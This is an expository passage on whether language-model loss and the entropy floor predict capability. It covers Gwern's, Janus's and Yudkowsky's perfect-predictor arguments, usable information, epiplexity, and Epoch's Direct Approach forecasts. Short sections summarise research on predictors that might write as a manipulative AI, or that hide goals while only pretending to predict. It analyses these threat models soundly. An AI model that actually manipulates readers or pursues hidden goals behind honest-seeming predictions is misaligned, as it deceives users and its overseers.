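Loss does not reliably predict skill across models trained on different data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compares open models from various sources and finds that models with the same loss can have different scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. We would expect this if two models reached the same average loss by learning different things, one perhaps more about chemistry and the other more about celebrities.

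Predicting how skill will change at larger scales is harder still. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that scores followed a simple linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. This is consistent with the single curves found by Du and colleagues, because two models with the same loss may be at the same point on a curve even if that curve stays flat before it climbs and so isn't linear.

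Loss also predicts less reliably what a model can do after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's parameters small. Models with lower loss usually did better on later tasks, but in three of the five groups, some models with lower loss did worse. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), models with clearly different perplexities scored almost the same after training on a set of language tasks, and their ranking changed. These models had only 16 million parameters, though, and may have been too weak for the differences in perplexity to matter.

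*The Coverage Principle* (2025) offers an explanation. It examined how often a model finds at least one good answer in many attempts, and found that models with lower loss could do worse. Success depended on coverage, meaning how consistently a model gives good answers enough probability for them to turn up. An example with two invented models, in which each question has one correct answer, shows how coverage and loss can conflict.

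| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 20% on every question | 90% on nine questions in ten, 0.01% on the tenth |
| Average loss on the correct answer | 1.61 nats | 1.02 nats |
| Solved at the first attempt | 20% | 81% |
| Solved within 50 attempts | almost 100% | 90% |

Model B has a much lower loss and gives better first answers, but it will almost never get some questions right. Model A can solve each of them occasionally. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Training can't reward a solution that never appears, so model A has more to gain from it. *Beyond Validation Loss* cites a 2026 study in which success within many attempts predicted a model's performance after reinforcement learning better than its ordinary scores did.

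### Skills that appeared between March and September 2026

Current models can do things that GPT-3 could not do in 2022, such as write coherently at length and solve competition mathematics. A more recent gap was learning to act in an unfamiliar environment. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with small interactive environments that resemble simple video games but have no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the environments. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model at the benchmark's release in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent.

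That gap has narrowed quickly. According to the foundation's later reports, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. These scores and the March score come from different models, so they do not trace the progress of a single system, but they show that the March score did not reflect a lasting limit of language models.

Part of the remaining gap depends on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for all developers, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Handling the model's notes and history differently thus added 37 points without changing the model or how well it predicts text.

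The improvement since March probably did not come mainly from lower text loss either. Scaling alone lowers the reducible loss slowly, so a large drop in six months is unlikely. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a skill while leaving the prediction of ordinary text unchanged, and the experiments with chat models showed that it can even make that prediction worse.

Reliability over many steps may matter a great deal in such environments. Suppose a game takes 100 moves and a single bad move loses it. A player who makes a good move 95 percent of the time wins 0.6 percent of games. Raising that 95 percent to 99.5 percent raises the win rate to 61 percent. Real environments allow some mistakes, and ARC-AGI-3 is not scored this way, but the example shows how a model could go from almost always failing to often succeeding by doing more consistently what it could already do most of the time.

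Researchers often describe reinforcement learning as mainly amplifying behaviour that the base model already shows occasionally, a view that *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews. Trained models do better than their base models when each has only a few attempts, but the base models often catch up when both have many. A base model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. After training, it might have the same chance on its first attempt.

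One weakness of this evidence is that a model given hundreds of attempts at a short-answer question can get it right by luck. A player is much less likely to get through a long game that way. The evidence also indicates that pretraining is essential to the result. *Primitives and Paths* describes experiments in which the same reinforcement learning amplified different behaviours when researchers changed the mixture of pretraining data. Because the two stages work together, it may not be possible to assign each a fixed share of the gain.

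One would need at least the losses of the base versions of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the same text, and their scores over many attempts. Outsiders can't measure either one, because the models that set these records are closed. A small drop in loss could still have mattered if it took a model past a threshold like the one Du and colleagues found.

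## What would a perfect predictor of text have to know and compute?

People have made several influential arguments about language models by imagining one that reaches the entropy floor, predicting text as well as possible, then working out what it would have to be able to do and using the answer to think about real models. Working out those abilities requires no data on how close any model has come to the floor, but it does require a clear idea of where the floor is, which depends on how much computation the predictor may use.

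### The last fraction of a bit

Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes how a model's loss falls during training. An untrained model needs 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies brings this down to about 5 bits, vocabulary and punctuation to 3 or 4, and associations between words to just under 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. From then on, its remaining mistakes are obvious to a reader but hardly affect the loss.

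In one example sentence, Janelle eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" incurs one bit of loss, which is only 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Gwern estimates that forgetting a character has died adds even less, under 0.0001 bits per character.

Gwern concludes that once a model has learned everything easy, it can only improve by getting better at causality, common sense and people's motives, so ideal prediction requires real understanding. This argument is about a perfect predictor, and the essay lists reasons why real models might not get that far. Learning the subtle patterns might take more text than exists, models 100 orders of magnitude larger, or a different architecture. A model might also keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Gwern thought GPT-3 had largely resolved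 these doubts, since it had gained new abilities as its loss fell.

The essay also claims that people achieve about 0.7 bits per character and that models were still more than 0.4 bits worse. This comparison is unsound. The 12 players in Cover and King's experiment achieved only 1.25 bits per character, even when their results were combined. Gwern puts GPT-3's loss at 1.73, but the formula behind that figure gives nats per token. At 4.3 characters per token, that is 0.58 bits per character, which is below the supposed human level. The error doesn't affect the essay's premise, which concerns how far models are from the entropy floor rather than from people.

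*larger language models may disappoint you* describes a possibility in which the premise is true but of little use. Most of the abilities people want might emerge only in a range of loss just above the entropy of text, so narrow that researchers would need vastly larger test sets to detect any progress within it.

### Learning what produced the text

The writer Janus similarly concluded in 2022 that a model whose loss kept falling towards its limit would have to learn every pattern that language records, including common sense, planning and the use of recorded knowledge. Janus called such models simulators. Repeatedly drawing a token from the model's predictions and adding it to the text plays out a scene that nobody wrote. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* explains that the model stands in for whatever process produced the real next word.

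Janus also argued that the limit on what a model can learn is "the conditional structure of the universe" that all the training texts together imply, rather than the ability of their best author. For example, one text might give a ship's position on Monday and another its speed and course. A predictor that combined them could work out where the ship was on Tuesday, which neither author may have known.

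Janus left open whether training could reach this limit, since some of the necessary predictions might be too hard to learn, or the texts might contain too little information. *The Limit of Language Models* goes further and claims that language models in the limit can learn the universe. This is too strong for a model that learns only from text, because a predictor gains nothing by distinguishing between two possible universes in which people would write exactly the same things.

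### Predicting an author and being one

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that models trained on human writing need not stop at human ability, because predicting a text may take more intelligence than writing it. For example, the internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Anyone can write such a list by multiplying primes, but predicting the primes from their product requires factoring it, which is far harder for large numbers.

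Predicting human mistakes is also harder than making them, because the predictor must know the person well enough to say which error is coming. Authors may spend hours on a passage, whereas GPT-4 has to predict each token within the number of steps its layers allow, which Yudkowsky guesses is 200.

The example of the primes is enough to establish his premise that the difficulty of predicting text is not limited by its writers' intelligence. Readers objected more to his statement that the task is "harder than being an actual human". One replied that being human has no upper limit either, since more intelligent people are better at predicting and at achieving their goals. Comparing the two tasks requires specifying how well each must be done. Predicting text almost perfectly is harder than managing an ordinary human life, but predicting it as well as GPT-2 does is not obviously harder.

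Another reader pointed out that we can infer little from the lowest possible loss about the loss a particular system can achieve. Defenders answered that the post was only about whether training still favours improvement beyond human ability, and the critic agreed with that narrower point. Yudkowsky wrote that GPT-4 was in many ways less intelligent than a person, and that no GPT would factor large numbers. His argument removes one reason to expect models to stop improving at human level, but it doesn't show how capable any real model will become.

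### What an accurate predictor would write

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask what people would get from using an accurate predictor. They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, in which people write about events, websites publish the writing, and developers collect and filter it. To predict that text well, a model needs some idea of the world that produced it.

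A prompt then works as evidence. Given the start of a document, the model infers what sort of world would contain it and predicts the rest. But the prompt shows only that such a document exists, not that its contents are true. Similarly, someone who sees a diamond on a security camera can't tell whether it is still in the vault or a thief has put a picture of it in front of the lens.

This matters most when people ask for something exceptional. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess must have come from extraordinary human players, while today it almost certainly came from a computer. Suppose computers play 1 percent of recorded games and half of their games are that strong, compared with one in 10,000 human games. Strong computer games then make up 0.5 percent of all games and strong human games about 0.01 percent, so a strong game has a 98 percent chance of being a computer's.

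Hubinger and colleagues apply this reasoning to a prompt that presents a full solution to the problem of making AI systems safe. People are unlikely to produce such a solution soon, so an accurate predictor might infer that an AI wrote the document, perhaps to manipulate its readers. The predictor would then continue the text as that AI would, even if the predictor itself had no such aim.

A human-level predictor could already be dangerous if it were predicting what a hostile AI would write, so this argument, unlike the one about the last bits, does not require a predictor close to the entropy floor. It does require the model to be a predictor of the world, which Hubinger and colleagues consider plausible for the models of the time but do not take for granted. Their alternatives include a loose collection of rules of thumb and an agent that only pretends to predict.

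### A hash printed before its text

Yudkowsky briefly mentions a hash followed by the text it was made from as another pair that is easy to write but hard to predict. A hash function turns any text into a scrambled code of fixed length. A computer can calculate the code almost instantly, but for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code except by trying one text after another.

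Suppose a page shows a hash of 64 hexadecimal digits, followed by the 20 random lower-case letters that produced it. There are 26²⁰ ≈ 2⁹⁴ such strings of letters, so each carries about 94 bits of information. The hash can take 2²⁵⁶ values, far more than the number of strings, so almost certainly no two strings share a hash. The hash therefore determines the letters, and their entropy given the hash is practically zero.

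A predictor with unlimited computing power could hash every possible 20-letter string, find the one that matches the hash, and predict each letter with certainty. A computer that tried a trillion strings per second would need about 600 million years to try them all. Any feasible predictor has to treat both the letters and the hash as random, since it cannot identify which hash values come from 20-letter strings.

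| Order on the page | Unlimited computation (bits) | Feasible computation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Hash, then letters | 94 + 0 = 94 | 256 + 94 = 350 |
| Letters, then hash | 94 + 0 = 94 | 94 + 0 = 94 |

The entropy of the pair is 94 bits in either order, or 1.1 bits for each of the 84 characters. If the letters come first, a program can reach this floor by computing the hash. If the hash comes first, no real machine could expect a loss below 4.2 bits per character. The entropy floor assumes no limit on computation, so it can lie well below the lowest loss a real predictor could reach.

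The size of the gap depends on how much searching the predictor can do. If the hash came from one of 100,000 English words instead of random letters, a computer could try them all in under a second. A language model could not do this if it had to answer at once, but it might if it could first work through the problem or run a program. It could also have memorised a well-known input and its hash. The gap also depends on hash functions being hard to reverse, which is widely believed but has not been proved for any of them.

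Hashes are rare in ordinary writing, but milder cases, such as a puzzle printed before its solution, are common. How much these cases contribute to the loss on web pages is unknown. They could account for some of the gap between current models and the floor, and no feasible amount of training would remove that part.

The example also weakens the argument that a perfect predictor must understand what it predicts. The unlimited predictor finds the letters by trying every possibility, with no insight into how to reverse the hash. It could handle many other texts the same way, by testing every possible explanation instead of thinking of a good one. Gwern notes a similar problem with algorithms that solve AI in theory but would need computers larger than the universe. The argument for understanding is stronger for predictors with limited computation, because they have to find shortcuts.

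### Information that a predictor can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) defines the floor for limited predictors. The paper starts with intercepted coded messages, which in Shannon's theory can contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans even if nobody can read them. Xu and colleagues instead measure how much information a chosen family of predictors can extract from them.

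Let V be such a family, for example all programs below a certain size that finish within a second. Each member f gives a probability distribution for Y, with or without access to X. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average loss that members of the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of −log f[X](Y)

H_V(Y) is the same minimum for predictors that do not see X. The usable information is the difference:

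I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. Under some natural restrictions on V, it becomes R², the usual measure of how well a regression line fits.

In the hash example, let V be the set of feasible programs. These programs need 94 bits to encode the letters with or without the hash, so the hash provides 94 − 94 = 0 bits of usable information about the letters. Given the letters, they need 0 bits instead of 256 to encode the hash, so the letters provide 256 bits of usable information about the hash. The mutual information is 94 bits in both directions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) emphasizes that usable information, unlike Shannon's mutual information, depends on direction.

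Processing a message can also increase its usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives decryption as an example. In Shannon's theory, merely transforming a message cannot increase the information it carries about something else, but decrypted text is clearly more useful to a limited reader than the encrypted original.

### How much structure a limited predictor can learn

The definition of usable information places no charge on the length of a program. A family that allowed programs of any length could include one with an enormous table of hashes and their texts. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, count the length of the program as well as its loss. Among all programs that can calculate the probability of some data X, and generate similar data, within T steps, they choose the program P that minimises:

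|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is its total loss on the data. At the minimum, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, S_T, which measures the structure that a predictor with this much time can learn. The second is the data's time-bounded entropy, H_T, which measures what that predictor still cannot predict and can never be lower than the ordinary entropy.

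A million fair coin flips have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any other. An endlessly repeated pattern has little of either. Data has high epiplexity only if a long program saves more bits of loss than it adds in length. X is a whole collection of data, so code that predicts a pattern found in many documents can save more bits than it adds.

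Finzi and colleagues prove that a feasible computation can produce output that appears random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no feasible test can distinguish from coin flips. If a 256-bit seed produced a million bits, the sequence's entropy would be 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole sequence. But its time-bounded entropy would be close to a million bits, and it would have almost no epiplexity. Strictly, the theorem describes what happens as the seed and the sequence grow, and it covers programs whose running time grows no faster than some power of the length.

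They also prove that the order of the data matters, using one-way permutations, which scramble each n-bit string into a different n-bit string and are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Predicting the scrambled string first and the original second gives a higher total loss than predicting them in the opposite order, and the difference grows faster than log n. This guaranteed gap is much smaller than the one in the hash example, but the proof assumes only that such permutations exist.

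To look for this effect in real models, Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on rows of black and white cells, where a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They used rule 30, under which calculating eight steps forward is easy but recovering the starting row is thought to be hard. The models reached the entropy floor when predicting forwards but remained above it when predicting backwards.

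A similar asymmetry exists in ordinary language. Finzi and colleagues cite studies in which models had a lower loss on English text in its normal order than in reverse. A document has the same entropy in both directions, so at least this much of the loss in reverse must be reducible. The difference may be due to the limits of current models rather than to anything as hard to reverse as a hash.

Harder data can also teach a model more. In another experiment, transformers learned from records of chess games, with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Predicting moves that lead to a given position is harder than following the moves to see where the pieces end up. With enough computing power, putting the position first produced both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. The proposed explanation is that this order forced the models to learn more about chess positions.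 At small computing budgets, the two orders gave the same results, presumably because the models had learned only surface patterns.

These figures are estimates, since nobody can search through all programs. A rough method adds up the gap between the loss at each step of training and the final loss. On random data the loss never falls, so the total is zero, and on very simple data it falls so fast that the total is small. This method usually gives several times as much epiplexity as a stricter, slower one, but the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

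More computing power usually lowers the time-bounded entropy and raises the epiplexity, so the floor for real machines tends to fall as computers improve. Finzi and colleagues also describe cases in which a limited predictor learns more than an unlimited one would need. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules determine how a grid of cells changes, and groups of cells form objects that move and collide. An unlimited predictor could just apply the rules, but one with less time has to learn the kinds of objects and how they behave, which is closer to what people mean by understanding.

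### What perfect prediction leaves out

A perfect predictor cannot know facts that its context and the statistics of the text leave open, however much it can compute. Yudkowsky mentions news stories that perhaps no person would be smart enough to predict, but predicting many of them would take more information rather than more intelligence. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of earthquakes, which even a very advanced predictor would be unlikely to foresee. The context often does not settle who is writing, and *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* points out that the predictor then has to give a weighted mixture of what many possible authors would write next.

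A perfect predictor will also repeat mistakes. If 70 percent of the pages that ask a certain question give the same wrong answer, the predictor minimises its loss by giving that answer a probability of 70 percent. Many people share the same popular misconceptions, so these are an exception to Gwern's argument that, for a language model, truth is whatever keeps predicting well, because there is one truth and many errors. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) argues that better prediction at first brings a model closer to the truth, but eventually only makes it model falsehoods more closely. A predictor at the floor might well have the information needed to recognise a misconception, but its loss depends only on predicting what people write.

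When authors choose freely between words such as "but" and "however", a perfect predictor can only assign each option the right probability. Even if the state of an author's brain determines the choice, the text does not contain that state, so unlimited computation does not help. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that gives a made-up word a 20 percent chance after reading the speaker's entire social media history. Because that history is in its context, the mind has a lower entropy floor than a predictor that sees only the conversation.

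A perfect score also does not imply any particular goal. Janus argued that a predictor can simulate agents with any aims, a thesis that Hubinger and colleagues consider basically right. The predictor can continue a villain's speech and then the hero's reply without sharing either character's goals. Training on fixed text gives a model no benefit from making later text easier to predict, because its predictions do not change that text. But a perfect score does not rule out hidden goals, because a system that predicted perfectly for some ulterior reason would give the same probabilities, and so have the same loss, as one with no goals.

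The loss also doesn't determine how a model responds to prompts that its source of text would never produce. Hubinger and colleagues consider a prompt presented as a forum post from 2050. A model trained on text up to 2022 might predict what people will write in 2050, or it might predict what someone in 2022 would write while pretending to be from the future. In their informal tests, a GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022 but accepted the same articles with earlier dates. If no text from 2050 can occur in the source, a model could continue the post either way and still have a loss exactly at the floor.

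## Does being close to the floor make a model like the perfect predictor?

A model close to the entropy floor resembles the perfect predictor on average, over text from the same source. The resemblance weakens over long passages and can fail completely in rare contexts. A low loss doesn't show how the model behaves on inputs that the source never produces. Arguments that extend conclusions about the perfect predictor to real models differ in how close they require the model to be, and on which inputs.

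### What a small reducible loss guarantees

The reducible loss is an average KL divergence, so Pinsker's inequality limits how far a model's probabilities can be from the perfect predictor's. If the divergence between two distributions is d nats, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(d/2). Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16 nats per token, which gives a limit of √0.08 ≈ 0.28. Its probability that the next token is a verb, for example, is off by at most 28 percentage points on average across contexts. At 0.01 nats per token, the limit would be 7 points.

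These gaps add up over a passage. A judge who knows both the true probabilities and the model's can use them to decide whether a person or the model wrote a text. If the true probability of the next token is 0.6 and the model's is 0.5, that token multiplies the odds in favour of a person by 1.2. On human text, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of 0.16 nats per token. A judge who starts with even odds therefore reaches odds of 100 to 1 (ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats) after about 4.6/0.16 ≈ 29 tokens, or 22 words. After 1,000 tokens, the odds are around 10⁶⁹ to 1.

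The judge would not need much more text to identify DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best open model on recent web text. If the floor is at its best estimate, the model is 0.024 bits per byte above it, and the judge needs about 280 bytes, or 46 words. With the lowest floor, ten words are enough. No such judge exists, since nobody knows the true probabilities, but the calculation shows that a small average gap adds up to a large difference over a short text.

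It also applies only to text that people wrote. When the model is the author, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the true one, averaged over the model's own writing, which the loss does not measure. In the earlier example, a model matches human authors except that it gives 1 percent of its probability to senseless tokens. The judge needs about 460 tokens of human text to reach odds of 100 to 1, but on the model's own text the first senseless token shows that the model wrote it, and that token is on average the hundredth.

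### Errors that the average hides

An average gap of 0.16 nats limits how common large errors can be. Gaps of 10 nats can affect at most 1.6 percent of tokens. The limit is very loose for rarer contexts. If some kind of context accounts for one token in 10,000, the model's average gap there could be as large as 0.16/0.0001 = 1,600 nats.

Real models won't come near that figure, but they can fail with a smaller gap. In the earlier example about tracking debts, 5 nats on such tokens was enough.

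Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found signs that the distance from the floor varies between kinds of text. When they compared models that differ only in their random seed, the models' predictions varied more on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and formal proofs than on web pages. This variation is part of the reducible loss, so at least this part of the distance is larger on specialised text. In the Pythia models, the variation also shrank more slowly with model size on difficult tokens than on easy ones, so difficult tokens accounted for a growing share of it.

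Contexts that never occur in the source have no weight in the average at all.

### From reducible loss to passing for human

The main attempt to turn the distance from the floor into a forecast is the "Direct Approach", which Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) describe in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They wrote it at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and both later worked on the new Chinchilla fit. They wanted to find an upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

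Barnett had tried a simpler method in 2021, described in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*. He extended the trend in perplexity until it reached an estimate of human level, which he took to be the entropy of text. But in a scaling law the loss reaches that value only with infinite compute, so the method implies that human-level AI would never arrive. The Direct Approach instead estimates how close to the floor a model needs to get.

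The central assumption is that a model nobody can tell apart from human experts must be at least as competent as they are, because any defect would reveal it. But a model that people can tell apart from experts isn't necessarily less competent. A Go program, for example, may be easy to recognise because it plays better than people.

Barnett and Besiroglu calculate how long a model can pass for human with a method that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. A judge starts with even odds, reads one token at a time, and stops on becoming 90 percent sure either way. At that point the odds are 9 to 1, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats. The judge ends up on the right side nine times out of ten and on the wrong side once, so the average evidence for the truth is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 ≈ 1.76 nats. Each token contributes the reducible loss on average, which gives:

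length in tokens ≈ 1.76 / reducible loss

For Chinchilla, with 0.157 nats in the new fit, this is about 11 tokens.

Human judges miss most of the evidence an ideal judge would use. The Direct Approach accounts for this with a slowdown factor, which divides the logarithm of the evidence from each token and so multiplies the length of text the judge needs. On average, this is equivalent to the judge noticing only a fixed share of the clues. A judge who notices one in 53 needs 53 times as much text, or about 590 tokens in Chinchilla's case.

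Nobody had measured the slowdown factor. The median of 53 comes from a poll of Epoch's staff, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. Barnett suggests that readers could instead choose a factor based on their own impression of a model. For example, someone who thinks Chinchilla can reason coherently over the length of a tweet but not a short blog post would pick a factor of at least 10 but less than 50. The technical report also proposes an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and signal when they are 90 percent confident about who wrote it.

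The staff poll also gave an 80 percent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the length over which a model has to pass. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* anchors this range to the average scientific paper, which is about 5,600 tokens long. Epoch chose papers because it thinks automating science is the most likely way for software to transform the economy.

The table combines these assumptions with the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, for developers who split compute optimally between model size and data. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations.

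| Slowdown factor | Chinchilla passes for | Compute to pass for one paper | Compute to pass for ten papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 tokens | 10³³ | 10³⁹ |
| 53 | 590 tokens | 10²⁹ | 10³⁵ |
| 290 | 3,200 tokens | 10²⁵ | 10³¹ |

To pass for ten times as long, a model needs a tenth of the reducible loss, which takes about 400,000 times the compute under this fit. Across the Delphi models, halving the reducible loss took about 260 times the compute. At that rate, reducing it to a tenth would take 100 million times the compute.

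### Compute estimates and dates

Assuming the training methods of 2022, Barnett put the hard upper limit for transformative AI at about 10⁴⁰ operations and his central estimate at 10³⁰ to 10³⁵. In May 2023, Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* concluded that a model trained with fewer than 10³⁵ operations could probably write text longer than a scientific paper that would pass for human. At the time, Barnett's estimate for transformative AI was centred on 10³² operations, give or take a factor of 1,000.

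A reader of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* objected that Barnett was treating an upper bound as a best guess. Barnett replied that his own estimate was lower for this reason. The interactive model makes a similar correction. It multiplies each requirement's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths, so a requirement of 10³⁹ becomes 10³⁵.

Epoch AI estimated when transformative AI would arrive by combining the compute requirement with projected growth in spending, hardware and the efficiency of training methods. The median date was 2029, with a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 90 percent chance by 2084. The page includes a warning that these results are not its authors' overall views.

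The dates depend heavily on the two polled quantities. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) varied them in a version of the forecasting model with a median of 2033. The median moved to 2076 if judges were only two to five times slower than an ideal one, and to 2057 if the language model had to pass for ten times as long.

The estimate of the floor also affected the forecast. In a separate version of the model, which used somewhat different assumptions, Convergence Analysis replaced the original Chinchilla constants with the new fit, which came from a better statistical analysis of old training runs. Models approach the floor sooner in the new fit, so the median compute requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044.

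### Objections to the Direct Approach

One of Barnett's readers objected that the irreducible term in a scaling law need not be the entropy of text. Barnett agreed, but thought the two would match if the models could represent a wide enough range of predictors. He accepted that the limited context window already prevents an exact match.

This objection is more damaging than his reply implies. Suppose the term is 0.05 nats per token above the entropy. These models would then stay that far from the floor even with unlimited compute, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 would catch them after about 1,900 tokens, a third of a paper. The calculated compute would not be an upper bound, because no amount of scaling with the same methods would be enough.

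Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, found the approach elegant and recommended publication, but disagreed with how it describes the judge. Sempere argued that people who knew they updated too slowly could correct for it, and that they are also likely to misread some of the evidence and update in the wrong direction. A model might also be almost perfect except for a few obvious giveaways, such as the badly drawn hands in some AI art.

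The last point can make the formula's estimates too low or too high. Suppose only one token in 1,000 of a model's text contains a clue, and each clue provides 20 nats of evidence. The average is 0.02 nats per token, so the formula gives 88 tokens for an ideal judge and about 4,700 for a human one. But an ideal judge has no evidence until the first clue, after about 1,000 tokens, and a human judge might spot that clue just as quickly. The same slowdown factor therefore can't describe both this model and one with many faint clues.

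The derivation also assumes that language is a process with stable statistics, in which a long enough sample represents the whole. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that this is an approximation. Sempere wondered whether the assumption could hold for texts reporting new discoveries. A reader of Barnett's post pointed out that what people write depends on events the text does not contain, and thought that ignoring this probably makes the forecasts too early.

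Other readers questioned the step from writing papers to doing science. A short equation can take a lot of thought, so the length of a finished paper may be the wrong measure of the thought it required. Research also requires experiments, and Barnett agreed that a model could reason well over long texts without immediately having much effect on the economy. One reader noted that the loss might keep falling because a model learned from more text unrelated to science, while its scientific ability stayed the same. The average loss over mixed text can't rule this out.

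Barnett thought the approach would most likely be useless for forecasting, but considered it better than the alternatives. The main alternative was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the compute needed. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later Epoch model called GATE used the same method as Cotra's report.

Barnett and Besiroglu have both given later dates than the interactive model's median of 2029. In May 2023, Barnett's own median was about 20 years away, after he allowed for regulation and other delays. In the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Besiroglu expected 2045 or later.

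### Claims about what training rewards

Yudkowsky's argument that training can favour improvement beyond human ability applies at any distance from the floor. As long as the reducible loss is above zero, better predictions exist, and a model that moves towards them gets a lower loss. Gwern's argument that only hard patterns are left to learn once a model has learned the easy ones also applies at any distance. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern judged that the scaling hypothesis still held up two years after GPT-3.

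These claims describe the direction in which the reward pushes a model, but they don't establish how far it will get. The reward for one rare skill can be tiny, like the 0.0005 nats in the debt-tracking example, and the model may reduce its loss more by learning something else. Critics of limit arguments therefore usually reply that learning biases matter more than the limit. A learning bias is a training method's tendency to find some solutions before others, such as frequent patterns before rare ones.

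At the floor, the loss determines every probability a model assigns in contexts that occur in the source. Above the floor, many different sets of predictions have the same loss, and the learning biases determine which set a model ends up with. These biases also matter at the floor, because Hubinger and colleagues' honest predictor and their agent that only pretends to predict could have the same loss. Anyone who wants to know which skills or motives a model will have needs to study its training, because reaching the floor doesn't determine them.

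### Claims that a model will behave like the perfect predictor

Other arguments use the perfect predictor to foresee what a real model will do. For example, Hubinger and colleagues warn that an accurate predictor might continue a solution to AI safety as an AI would. This applies to a real model only if the model is close to the perfect predictor on that kind of document, and a low average loss is very weak evidence that it is. If similar text made up one token in a billion, a gap of 10 nats per token on that text would raise the average loss by a hundred-millionth of a nat.

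Disagreement between models trained with different seeds is a more direct reason for doubt. Such models have almost the same loss, but where their predictions differ, at most one of them can match the perfect predictor. If they disagree more on specialised text, their similar average losses are a poor guide to how either will behave on it.

Defenders can answer that models don't learn each context separately, so what a model learns about authors, dates and evidence from common text may also guide it in rare cases. The informal tests by Hubinger and colleagues offer some support. A GPT-3.5 model used the date on a newspaper article when judging whether it was authentic, as a good predictor would. Barnett similarly argued that GPT-3.5 had learned something about how people write poems, since it could write new ones and was not just copying its training text.

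Both examples show that a model can resemble the perfect predictor in some respects while still far from the floor, but they don't show which respects. Researchers therefore have to test the resemblance on the cases they care about. They can measure the loss on new formal proofs and try to estimate a floor for them. A forum post from 2050 has no true distribution to compare with, so the perfect predictor's behaviour is undefined there.

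### Claims that scaling is nearly exhausted

If only about 5 percent of the best open model's loss is reducible, we can conclude that larger models have almost nothing left to gain only if skill tracks the average loss. There is evidence that it often does. Huang and colleagues found that average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell. Epoch AI argues that AI progress is predictable, citing a 2023 study in which Owen found that scaling-law losses account adequately for performance on most of the tasks he considered. Averages over many tasks also rose smoothly, even where single tasks improved in jumps.

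Even if such a straight line continued all the way to the floor, which is the assumption most favourable to the claim, the conclusion would depend on where the floor is. With the best estimate of the floor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base could lower its loss by another 0.024 bits per byte. That is about a quarter of the 0.089 bits between it and Qwen2.5-72B, so perfect prediction would bring about a quarter of the improvement that separates those two models. With the lowest floor, its loss could fall by 0.106 bits, and the remaining improvement would be larger than the difference between the two models.

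The percentage is also a poor measure of how much a model can still improve. In Arora and Goyal's theory, each halving of the reducible loss doubles the number of skills that a model can reliably combine. In the Direct Approach, each halving doubles the length of text over which the model passes for human, however small the remaining gap. If either is right, a model can keep gaining important abilities while its loss barely changes.

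Neither theory has been confirmed near the floor, and Lourie and colleagues found that scores often depart from simple trends, which is a reason to distrust any extrapolation. Scaling could still become impractical because each halving of the reducible loss takes so much compute. But this problem doesn't depend on being near the floor, since the next halving would take no less compute if the reducible loss were large.

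### Claims that imitation stops at human level

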